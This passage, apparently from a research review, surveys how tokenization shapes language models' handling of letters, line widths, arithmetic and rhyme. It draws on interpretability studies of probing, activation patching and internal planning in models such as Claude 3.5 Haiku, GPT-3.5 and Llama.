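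This process continues even when the letters in the input are separated. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given ordinary text one character at a time rebuild the words in their early layers. Letters from the same original token attend to one another, and the model then relies on the recovered word to understand the text. The model uses single letters mainly to recover the units it trained on, whereas the interface view implies that they should give it what a reader has. This reliance on familiar units may be why Tang and colleagues could repair more glitch tokens with familiar chunks than with single characters.

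### Counts that never reach the answer

Letter counts also become readable in the early layers. *SubTokenTest* (2026) trained probes to predict how often each letter occurs in a piece of text from the model's activations at the last token. The probes did badly at the embedding, because the last token had not yet received any information from the earlier ones, but their scores rose steeply within two or three layers. They did worse on meaningless strings and on text with scanning errors than on ordinary words.

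*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* looked for the count inside the same small models that answered barely better than chance. It checked individual tokens, the end of the word and the end of the whole question, using up to 1,000 dictionary words for each possible count, with no word in both training and test. According to the summary in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), the correct count is present in the early and middle layers, and late layers suppress it. On this evidence, the models' wrong answers don't come from a lack of information about letters.

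However, a linear probe adds up its inputs, so this interpretation may be wrong. If the model's activations hold a separate trace of each r, a probe trained to output the total may be doing the addition itself, and the model may never have had a total to suppress.

Experiments that change a model's internal numbers are better evidence, and researchers have run them for lists of items, though not for letters. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear readout in the early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, and was considerably less accurate in the last layer. The researchers then replaced the internal numbers for the last eight to twelve items of a list with those from a list of a different length, leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses a stored count, it should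 continue from the other list's total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did exactly that in 10 of 13 cases, but the larger gpt-oss-120b did so in only 7 of 18. When the two lists had the same count, the replacement changed nothing.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about counting repeated tokens. It calls the problem a failure of routing, meaning that the model represents the count internally but does not pass it on to the answer. Letter counting may fail in the same way.

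### How Claude measures a line

The most detailed study of how a model recovers a property of characters is about line length rather than spelling. Many emails, source files and scanned documents break lines to keep them within a fixed width. Someone writing on paper can see the edge approaching, but a language model has to predict the line break from token numbers, which include neither widths nor positions on a page.

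Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer Anthropic, does this. In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line:

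50 − 42 = 8, and 8 < 10

When the researchers changed the element to tin, the word fit and the model wrote it on the same line. In tests with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model reliably placed line breaks by the third line.

To do this, the model first needs the length of each token. It has learned these lengths, and its embeddings group tokens by them. It then adds up the lengths since the last line break. Several attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) share this work, each making a rough estimate. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the last line break, so its output indicates a short line. It then shifts its attention to the recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output indicates about 40 characters, because about eight tokens of roughly five characters each must have passed.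 It lowers this figure if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

Other heads switch over at different points, so their combined output is more accurate than any one of them. The summed output of five first-layer heads accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count, and adding second-layer heads raises this to 97%. A probe that reads the count at this stage is still typically off by about five characters.

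The model stores the counts along a curve that twists through six dimensions, with neighboring counts close together. This curve is the "manifold" of the paper's title. A single number that grew along the line would need either enormous values or steps so small that 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart. Giving each of 150 counts its own direction would take up too much room.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the current character count with the line width. At line breaks, the model stores the widths of earlier lines on a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve so that the two align when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the earlier line break, which signals that the edge is near. A single head would give similar signals with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different rotations. Near the end of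 the network, it compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses this count. When they removed the six dimensions that hold it, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks, while its other predictions barely changed. When they replaced the count at the end of the aluminum example with the count from a shorter or longer line, the model's prediction about the break changed accordingly.

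This result shows that a model can learn some properties of text that its tokens don't show. Line width depends on characters, and the model reconstructs it well enough to use it. But this task is easier than spelling. The model needs only each token's length, not an ordered list of its letters. It also gets practice from every line of fixed-width text in training, whereas questions about letters are rare. And it can often still break a line in the right place when its estimate is off by a few characters, while a letter count that is off by one is wrong.

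### Characters that mislead the count

Once the researchers knew how the model measures a line, they looked for text that would make it measure wrongly. They noticed that some attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to program code, these characters mark off a header, so counting from there can make sense.

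The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example while keeping the line the same length. The model had given the line break a probability of 0.79 before the insertion, but no longer predicted it afterward. As the researchers had expected, the heads now divided their attention between the line break and the inserted characters.

They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the line break's probability somewhat but left it as the most likely prediction. A few, mostly marks common in program code, disrupted the prediction badly. The pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to do more damage, which supports the proposed mechanism.

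Inserting "@@" also affected the model's answers when the researchers had it compare the lengths of two lines directly. Its choice then depended on how much text followed the "@@", as though the line began there.

Gurnee's group calls these cases visual illusions and compares them with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. On one common explanation, people make this error because they apply what they have learned about depth to a flat drawing. The model likewise seems to apply what it has learned about code to ordinary prose. The researchers call the parallel suggestive but don't claim a direct analogy. The cues that cause the errors are certainly different, since typing "@@" in the middle of a printed line would not make the line look shorter to a person.

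## Arithmetic and the way numbers are split

Arithmetic isolates the effect of tokenization better than spelling does. Putting spaces between the letters of a word changes its tokens but also makes the word look unusual, whereas 8302080 and 8,302,080 are both ordinary ways to write the same number. Researchers can therefore give a model the same sum twice, with the digits grouped into different tokens each time, and compare its answers.

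### How tokenizers split numbers

Byte-pair encoding treats digits like letters, so early vocabularies contained whichever numbers were common in the text they were built from. GPT-3's tokenizer has a token for 710 but none for 711, as Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts*. Recent years and round numbers such as 10000 also got their own tokens. According to the blog post *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), this uneven coverage forces a model to relearn the rules of arithmetic for different tokens and to memorize many sums.

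Most developers have since adopted a fixed rule. Some split every number into single digits, while others have a token for every number of up to three digits and cut longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen uses single digits and OpenAI's recent open models use groups of three. The GPT-5 series also used groups of three, since it had the same tokenizer as GPT-4o.

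| Rule | How 1234567 splits | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None, only byte-pair encoding | Irregularly | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 1·2·3·4·5·6·7 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Groups of three from the left | 123·456·7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1·234·567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

The last rule is the rarest. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers chose this rule because of Singh and Strouse's results. Their first implementation took minutes to split some documents with very long strings of digits, so they had to rewrite it.

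Information about how newer Claude models split numbers is second-hand. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models with a token for every number up to 999. Hugging Face's article *From Digits to Decisions* mentions a rumor that Claude groups digits from the right.

### Columns that do not line up

In written addition, ones go under ones and tens under tens. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left can break this alignment. In 86421 + 3975 = 90396, it splits the numbers being added into 864|21 and 397|5, so the last token covers the tens and ones in the first number but only the ones in the second.

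| Groups of three | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 864·21 | 397·5 | 903·96 |
| From the right | 86·421 | 3·975 | 90·396 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, as commas group them in long numbers, the model can add matching tokens. To add 86,421 and 3,975, it can add the last tokens, 421 + 975 = 1,396, then write 396 and carry 1. The first tokens and the carried 1 give 86 + 3 + 1 = 90, so the answer is 90,396.

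When digits are grouped in threes from the left, 86421 + 3975 is split into 864|21 + 397|5, so the token 864 stands for hundreds but 397 stands for tens. To get the answer's first token, the model has to split 397 tens into 39 hundreds and 7 tens, then add 864 + 39 = 903. To get the second, it has to combine the 7 tens with the 5 in the next token to make 75, then add 21 + 75 = 96.

The model also can't tell a token's place value from the token alone. The token 864 represents hundreds in 86,421 but thousands in 864,210. *IGC* (2025), a paper about building a calculator into Llama 3.1, explains that a digit's place from the right depends on the length of the whole number, which makes it much harder to learn.

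### The same sums with and without commas

Singh and Strouse tested whether this matters in practice. OpenAI's service accepts text rather than tokens, so they used commas to change the grouping. The tokenizer has no tokens that combine digits with commas, so a comma always forces a split.

In a test of 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 75.6% correctly when the numbers were written without commas and 97.8% when they were written with commas. GPT-4 from the same month scored 84.4% and 98.9%.

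Commas probably help because of how they group the digits, rather than because they are familiar or because the extra tokens give the model more passes in which to compute. When the researchers tested these explanations, spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas if they marked the same groups. Separators that marked groups from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

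On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 missed only 56 of 900 sums written without commas in which the answer was as long as one of the two numbers. So it could usually add numbers of unequal length, even though their tokens didn't line up. But when the answer was longer than both numbers, it got only 8.25% right.

For example, GPT-3.5's tokenizer turns 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 into

830·208·0 + 352·945·6 = 118·315·36

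The tokens of the two numbers line up with each other but not with those of the answer. In sums of this kind, nearly every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Here the fourth digit is 3, the sum of the last digits of 830 and 352 plus a carry. Those two digits are in the first token of each number, but their sum belongs in the second token of the answer.

The number of carries in a sum had little effect on accuracy. Singh and Strouse argue that such regular errors suggest the model follows a systematic but flawed procedure, since a model that loosely matched sums to similar ones from training would make more varied mistakes.

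GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples showed it how to rewrite the problem with commas before solving, it did almost as well as when the problem already had them. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. This resembles spelling out a word before counting its letters, because the model needs the regrouped digits as new input.

The effect of commas was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers presume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming a bad grouping of digits.

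### Later tests and newer ways to write numbers

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, but later tests have found similar effects. Hugging Face changed the tokenizer of Llama 3 8B to group digits from the right without using commas. The model's average accuracy in addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%, although it had trained on digits grouped from the left.

One of Hugging Face's results does not fit the alignment explanation. When the numbers' length was a multiple of three and the answer had an extra digit, grouping digits from the left worked slightly better, even though this misaligned the answer's groups with those of both numbers.

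*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that correctly placed commas left accuracy about the same or improved it in some newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did poorly with formatted numbers. It receives numbers as single digits, so commas can't improve how the digits are grouped, but the paper doesn't present this as a full explanation.

These tests changed the grouping after training. Hugging Face also trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same data with different tokenizers. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, on simple arithmetic problems.

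| Digits in the numbers | Byte-pair encoding only | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | 37 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Splitting numbers into single digits clearly worked best for numbers with three or more digits. One possible reason is that a model has to learn to add only 100 pairs of single digits, but a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The differences between tokenizers were smaller for word problems.

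Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, propose another reason. A model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits in a single pass, and training treats the whole token as right or wrong. If the model writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens, it gets a pass for each digit, and training corrects each one individually. On this view, how the answer is split into tokens matters more than how the question is split.

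To test this, they trained four-layer models on sums of three-digit numbers and varied the two kinds of token separately. They wrote all numbers backwards, so that each carry came from digits the model had already written. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, whichever way they received the question, but models that wrote whole numbers did not. These are the accuracies of the five best saved versions of each model.

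| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0 |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 |

These figures suggest that the question's tokens also affect accuracy. Among the models that wrote whole numbers, the best accuracy rose from 85.3% to 98.9% when the question was given in single digits. GPT-3.5 likewise needed the question regrouped as well as the answer.

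Researchers often overlook differences in how models split numbers when they compare them. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models that split them differently without saying so.

However, changing the tokens is not an easy fix for a general-purpose model. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compared ordinary byte-pair encoding with controlled digit groups, special number encodings and byte-level models. None of the three offered a better trade-off between arithmetic and general language ability than byte-pair encoding. For the digit groups, the researchers transferred an existing model's abilities to a new tokenizer, which may explain why their results differ from Hugging Face's.

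*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) proposes labeling each group of three digits with its magnitude, so that a token such as "234m" always means 234 million. This requires about 10,000 new tokens if each combination of digits and label gets its own token, or ten if the labels are separate tokens.

### How models represent and add numbers

Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token, so the digits are hidden from it, like the letters in "berry". Levy and Geva found that the model learns the digits anyway. They trained probes to place each digit on a circle with ten positions, where 9 is next to 0. On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama 3 and 92% for Mistral 7B, which receives each digit as a separate token. A probe trained to place the whole number on one larger circle was right less than 1% of the time.

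The researchers then changed Llama 3's internal values to test whether the model uses these circles. For example, moving the tens digit of 375 to the opposite side of its circle should turn the number into 325. The model wrote the exact intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, though about half of its answers were close. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model may also store the number in other ways.

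Models can apparently learn the digits in number tokens much better than the letters in word tokens, unsurprisingly, since numbers up to 999 follow a strict pattern and English spelling does not. But the tokens can't be too large. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on six-digit addition with three-digit tokens learned repeating codes for numbers, such as one for the last digit. A model that received most six-digit numbers as single tokens learned no such codes.

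Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models use such codes to add numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the representation of a number *a* as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

*C* is a table of weights that converts these nine values into the model's internal numbers. Each cosine and sine pair works like the hand of a dial that goes round once every *T* steps. When 36 and 59 are added, the hand on the dial of ten starts at 6, moves nine steps and lands on 5. The hand on the dial of 100 starts at 36, moves 59 steps and lands on 95. The plain *a* term grows steadily, so it can distinguish 95 from 195, which the dials can't.

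In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers copy both helices to the last token. Feedforward layers then combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. As a test, the two researchers replaced the model's full representation of a number with the nine-value helix. The helix had 86% of the full representation's effect on the answer, while a polynomial with as many terms had 37%. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the same size, so models may also use other encodings for those tasks.

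Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model uses the same last-digit fact even when it isn't asked to add. When it predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it combines the 6 with the 9 of 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get a year ending in 5. When researchers replaced the fact for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

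The researchers also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers had traced a different one. The model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it calculates.

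Tokenization doesn't obviously cause this method, though the method may seem unhuman. People also memorize single-digit sums and estimate rough sizes, and the dials reflect the decimal system used for numbers in the training text.

### Errors that remain after regrouping

Carrying remains a problem even with better grouping. The sum 347 + 652 is 999, but 347 + 653 is 1,000, so the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer. A model normally writes the first digit first, so it has to work out the carries before writing the digits in the columns they come from.

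Baeumel and colleagues found signs that models learn to look ahead for this reason. When the models wrote single digits in normal order, a probe could predict the second digit of the answer before the model had written the first. The probe was right 29% or 69% of the time, depending on how the model received the question. With reversed numbers, where looking ahead is unnecessary, it was right only 11% or 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

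Carrying probably also explains most of GPT-3.5's remaining errors. With commas, it missed 25 of Singh and Strouse's 1,300 sums, and in 24 of these it was off by one in the last digit of a token. A missed or wrongly added carry from the next group would cause this error. Asking the model to write the answer backwards avoids the problem, and Singh and Strouse cite earlier studies in which this improved addition.

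Long multiplication is harder. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products of single digits, and a middle digit of the answer depends on several of them as well as on carries. Grouping digits from the right did not improve multiplication in the models Hugging Face trained. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, by Feng, Yang and colleagues, finds through theoretical analysis that transformers whose internal calculations have low precision fail at multiplying whole numbers and at adding long lists of them, a limit unrelated to tokenization. As with counting, a model can also perform only a fixed number of steps in a single pass.

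Models also make errors in individual digits that better grouping doesn't address. Levy and Geva had Llama 3 add sets of seven numbers, with sums kept below 1,000 so that every number was a single token. Most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. When comparing numbers, the model was wrong about as often when they differed in the hundreds digit (8%) as when they differed in the ones digit (6%).

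Similar errors occur in newer models. In the counting tests of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, the most common wrong answer from Google's gemma-4-26b was ten too low. This happened whether the model wrote the number in digits or words, so the tokens of the written answer can't be the cause.

### Why models say 9.11 is larger than 9.9

Many models have rated 9.11 as larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this error to tokenization. Many tokenizers split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model rates 9.11 as larger because it compares the last tokens, and 11 is larger than 9.

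But models can make this error without a token for 11. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8. It correctly finds that the whole-number parts are equal, then ranks .11 above .8 on the grounds that 11 is larger than 8. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model received the 11 as two separate 1s. It still treated the digits after the point as a whole number, which is wrong for decimals but correct for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

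The wording of the question may also matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies the hypothesis that this failure in Llama 3.1 depends on the prompt's format, and compares prompts that contain the same two numbers. If the hypothesis is right, the numbers' tokens alone can't explain the error, though three-digit tokens may still make it more likely.

Small models have trouble comparing numbers in general. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters compared numbers written in different notations with 50% to 70% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4.1 scored above 92%. Llama 2 and Mistral, whose tokenizers split numbers into single digits, almost always chose whichever number came second.

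## Rhyme and the sound of words

Unlike counting letters or adding numbers, recognizing rhyme takes more than seeing the characters, because rhyme depends on how people pronounce words. This is difficult for a model trained only on text because its tokens hide the spelling, and English spelling shows only part of the sound.

| Pair | Same last three letters? | Do they rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| light, night | Yes | Yes |
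| bead, head | Yes | No |
| bread, said | No | Yes |
| bead, read | Yes | Only in the present tense |

A model that received single letters could match "light" with "night" by comparing their endings. But it would still have to learn from another source that "bead" and "head" don't rhyme and that "bread" and "said" do. "Read" is harder still, because it rhymes with "bead" in "I like to read" and with "bed" in "I read it yesterday".

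### Why GPT-3 rhymed badly

The idea that tokenization hurts rhyme dates from GPT-2 and GPT-3. An early user who tried GPT-3 on poems, parodies and jokes in June 2020 found that it was better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but had improved much less at rhyme, alliteration and puns. Its output seemed to follow the form of a pun and to place rhymes where they belonged, but the words didn't sound right.

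One of his test jokes was that the television channel Adult Swim calls its shops "Brick and Morty". The joke combines "brick and mortar" with *Rick and Morty*, a cartoon on that channel. GPT-3 mentioned both the cartoon and the shops, but explained the pun as one on a brick-and-mortar store and a brick in a building. In a conversation about cat puns, it described replacing "fish" with "cats" as a pun, although the two words don't sound alike.

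He blamed byte-pair encoding for GPT-3's difficulty with rhyme. Two words that look and sound alike may share no tokens, so a model can't simply learn that words with the same ending usually rhyme. He thought it had to memorize rhymes pair by pair, and a group of only 30 rhyming words contains 435 pairs. He predicted that no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently and that larger models would do only slightly better.

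His own attempts to get around the tokens had mixed results. Putting spaces between letters clearly helped GPT-3 with anagrams, and exposing the relevant letters helped with acrostics. But neither spaced letters nor phonetic notation improved its rhymes as much. Tokens may not have been the main obstacle to rhyme, or GPT-3 may never have learned to connect spaced letters with sounds because it had seen so little spaced text in training.

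Another user noticed that GPT-3 seemed to write Russian one letter at a time, which should have made the spelling visible to the model, but it produced gibberish when asked for Russian rhymes and puns. Russian made up only about 0.18% of GPT-3's training data, though, so the model may just have been bad at Russian.

Other people suspected that the real problem was having to write from left to right without revising, which has nothing to do with tokens. A poet who ends a line with "orange" and only then looks for a rhyme is stuck, however well she knows the sounds of words. If this explanation is right, a model should rhyme well only when it can plan the end of a line in advance.

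### Scores for rhyme, syllables and pronunciation

*PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) tested six models on three tasks in American English. In the rhyme task, each model had to list five rhymes for a given word. The researchers checked the answers against an online rhyming dictionary, which listed an average of about 1,200 rhymes per word, including near rhymes. *P-CoT* (2025), a study of prompting methods that reuses the benchmark, gives the exact size of the word list as 199 common and 110 rare words.

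In the second task, the model counted the syllables in a sentence. In the third, it wrote a word's pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet, and the whole transcription had to be correct. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Rhymes for common words | Rhymes for rare words | Syllables | Pronunciation of common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1 | 46.1 | 23.3 | 51.9 |
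| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.5 | 42.7 | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 62.4 | 39.6 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.4 | 17.5 | 6.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 32.4 | 15.6 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 25.1 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| People | 86.4 | 60.4 | 90.0 | – |

The human scores come from two native speakers for rhyme and one fluent speaker for syllables, so they are rough. People scored only 60.4% on rare words, perhaps because they didn't know how to pronounce some of them. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that their reference lists may be incomplete.

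From common to rare words, GPT-4's score fell by 23 points and the human score by 26. A model that memorizes rhymes pair by pair should do much worse on words it has seldom seen, and should lose more than people, who can sound out unfamiliar words. The comparison is too small to be conclusive, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 depended on memorized pairs more than people do.

Syllable counting adds another source of error, because the model has to add up its counts. In one published example, Llama 2 listed the number of syllables in each word of a 16-syllable sentence. It gave "meets" and "woods" two syllables each and "cabin" only one, but the numbers in its list still add up to 16. Llama 2 nevertheless reported a total of 11, which is the number of words in the sentence, and it made the same mistake in a second example. A low score on syllable counting can therefore have little to do with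 tokens or sounds.

To look for a direct effect of tokenization in the pronunciation task, Suvarna and colleagues divided the common words into those that OpenAI's tokenizer keeps whole, about 30%, and those it splits. All six models did better on the whole words. GPT-4 transcribed 58.0% of them correctly, compared with 49.2% of the split words, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 64.8% and 47.3%. The researchers suggest that splitting a word destroys information about its sound.

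This interpretation has two problems. The study used OpenAI's tokenizer to sort the words for every model, including the four from other developers, and Claude showed the largest gap. Words that get their own token also tend to be shorter and more common, which would make them easier for any model. If the effect is real, it suggests that a model can learn the sound of a token as a unit and has more trouble combining the sounds of several pieces. Being unable to see the letters wouldn't by itself explain the mispronunciations, because a whole-word token hides the letters completely and the models pronounced those words best.

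The scores show that models trained on tokens had already learned a good deal about English pronunciation. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't measure how well the best systems of late 2026 can rhyme.

### Speech sounds inside a text-only model

Memorizing rhymes pair by pair is inefficient. A group of 30 rhyming words contains 435 pairs, but a model that learned how each word sounds would need only 30 entries, one per word. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) looked for such entries in the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a very small model trained only on text.

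Researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the embedding of a word's token, which of 44 English speech sounds the word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of words. A probe trained on random embeddings scored 42%, probably through memorization or lenient scoring, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the 96% alone.

A probe for sounds might really be detecting letters, which models also store in their embeddings. To find out whether the model uses the information for rhyming, the researchers changed the vowel in a word's embedding and asked for rhymes:

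new embedding = *E* + *c* · (μ − ξ)

*E* is the word's original embedding, ξ is the probe's direction for the word's vowel, μ is the direction for a different vowel, and *c* sets the strength of the change. They pushed "leet", which has the vowel of "bead", towards the vowel of "bed". As *c* increased, the predicted rhymes shifted from words with the first vowel to words with the second.

They then looked for the part of the model that uses this information. They asked the model for rhymes with "clean", which it answered with "keen", and for rhymes with "track", which it answered with "back". They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the answer from one word towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, one head in layer 12 scored 0.48. The next best part of the model scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

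This head attends to the word that needs a rhyme and passes on information about its sound. When the researchers translated the head's output into tokens, they found pieces of text that sound like the word, some in other scripts. The tokens for "plush" included an Arabic letter pronounced "sh", those for "clean" a Hindi "een", and those for "grab" a Japanese "bu". These scripts share no letters with English, so spelling alone can't explain the match, which makes this the best evidence in the study that the model represents sound.

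Two other heads attend to the text in almost the same way. With all three switched off, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token. It instead built words from pieces, such as "l" and "ush" to rhyme with "plush", which only sometimes rhymed. If any one of the three was left on, the model could rhyme as before.

Llama arranges vowels somewhat as phoneticians do. The standard phonetic chart places each vowel by the position of the tongue, from front to back and from high to low. In Llama's internal numbers, front vowels lie at one end and back vowels at the other, though a few, including the vowel in "bit", are out of place. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this is because of how English combines those vowels with others.

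### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

To write a rhyming poem, a model has to know which words rhyme and write lines that lead up to them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

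The researchers found that Claude was already representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written a word of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and pick a rhyme only at the end of that line. The rhyme is difficult because "grab it" is two words and "rabbit" is one, and they are spelled differently. Part of the model's activity at the line break favored words containing the "ab" sound of "grab".

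To test whether this was a plan, the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" at the line break. Claude then wrote a line ending in "habit" and changed the middle to fit, dropping the comparison with an animal. When they suppressed both words and added a representation of "green" from another poem, the line tended to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other token had no effect.

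The researchers repeated this with 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the representation of "rabbit" or "green" each time, and Claude ended the line with the planned word in 70% of cases. One line they count as a success ends in "hare", so the added representation seems to have carried the word's meaning as well as its form. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Claude didn't plan in the other poems or their method missed the plan.

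*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method to look for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme groups, such as words that rhyme with "light". To shift a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference between its internal numbers at the end of lines from the two groups, then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token.

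Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme group, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one. Steering worked less well in the models that were worst at rhyming without it.

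The researchers also tested whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme. They took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the models to complete what was left. Even without a first line to rhyme with, all the models chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance would predict. So even small models prepare for a rhyme before they reach it, despite writing one token at a time, though larger models do it better.

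### Was the sound ever in the text?

In an online discussion about tokenization, one participant argued that rhyme is hard for models because text never contained the necessary information, not because of tokens. He described pronunciation as something extra that speakers attach to the written language. For example, he said, a model couldn't tell that "read" and "bead" don't rhyme even if it had a tool for enlarging the letters.

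Another participant answered that spelling reflects pronunciation quite closely, even in English. He pointed to spelling pronunciations, in which people start saying a word the way it is written, and argued that these are striking because they are exceptions. He thought tokens hide most of the evidence a model could use to work out how words sound. The first participant replied that he had only meant that letters don't carry all the information, and they never quite settled what they disagreed about.

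The spelling of "read" doesn't determine its pronunciation, so removing the tokenizer would not solve that case. The surrounding words usually do, and a model receives them whether the text is split into letters or tokens. A large collection of text also contains much evidence about sound beyond the spelling of individual words. Poems put rhyming words at the ends of lines, dictionaries give pronunciations, and people write "nite" for "night". The vowel chart that Llama learned is strong evidence that text contains information about sound.

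The second participant had a stronger argument against relying on tools. A model can look up rhymes only because experts have compiled rhyming dictionaries, and nobody has compiled a dictionary for every quality of words a writer might care about.

### How much tokenization explains

Maar and colleagues found that larger models generally rhyme better than smaller ones in the same family, contrary to a 2020 prediction that larger models would hardly improve. This holds even though all models in a family such as Gemma 3 share a tokenizer. Versions with extra training in following instructions also generally rhyme better. The smallest instruction-trained Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, even rhymed slightly better than the instruction-trained Qwen3 with 8 billion.

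Splitting a word into several tokens also seems to have little effect on rhyming. Gemma 2's tokenizer keeps 72% of the test's rhyming words whole, while Llama 3's and Qwen3's keep only 51%. The results barely changed when the researchers looked only at opening lines whose last word was a single token in every model. Single-token words were a little easier to rhyme, perhaps because they are more common.

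These comparisons can't rule out a disadvantage that all the models share, since they all receive tokens. Tokenization probably explains a good part of GPT-3's trouble with rhyme, because it made the regular patterns of English spelling hard to learn. Larger models and better training have overcome much of that difficulty without replacing tokens. Some of the remaining errors come from irregular spelling, which would also cause errors in a model that received letters.

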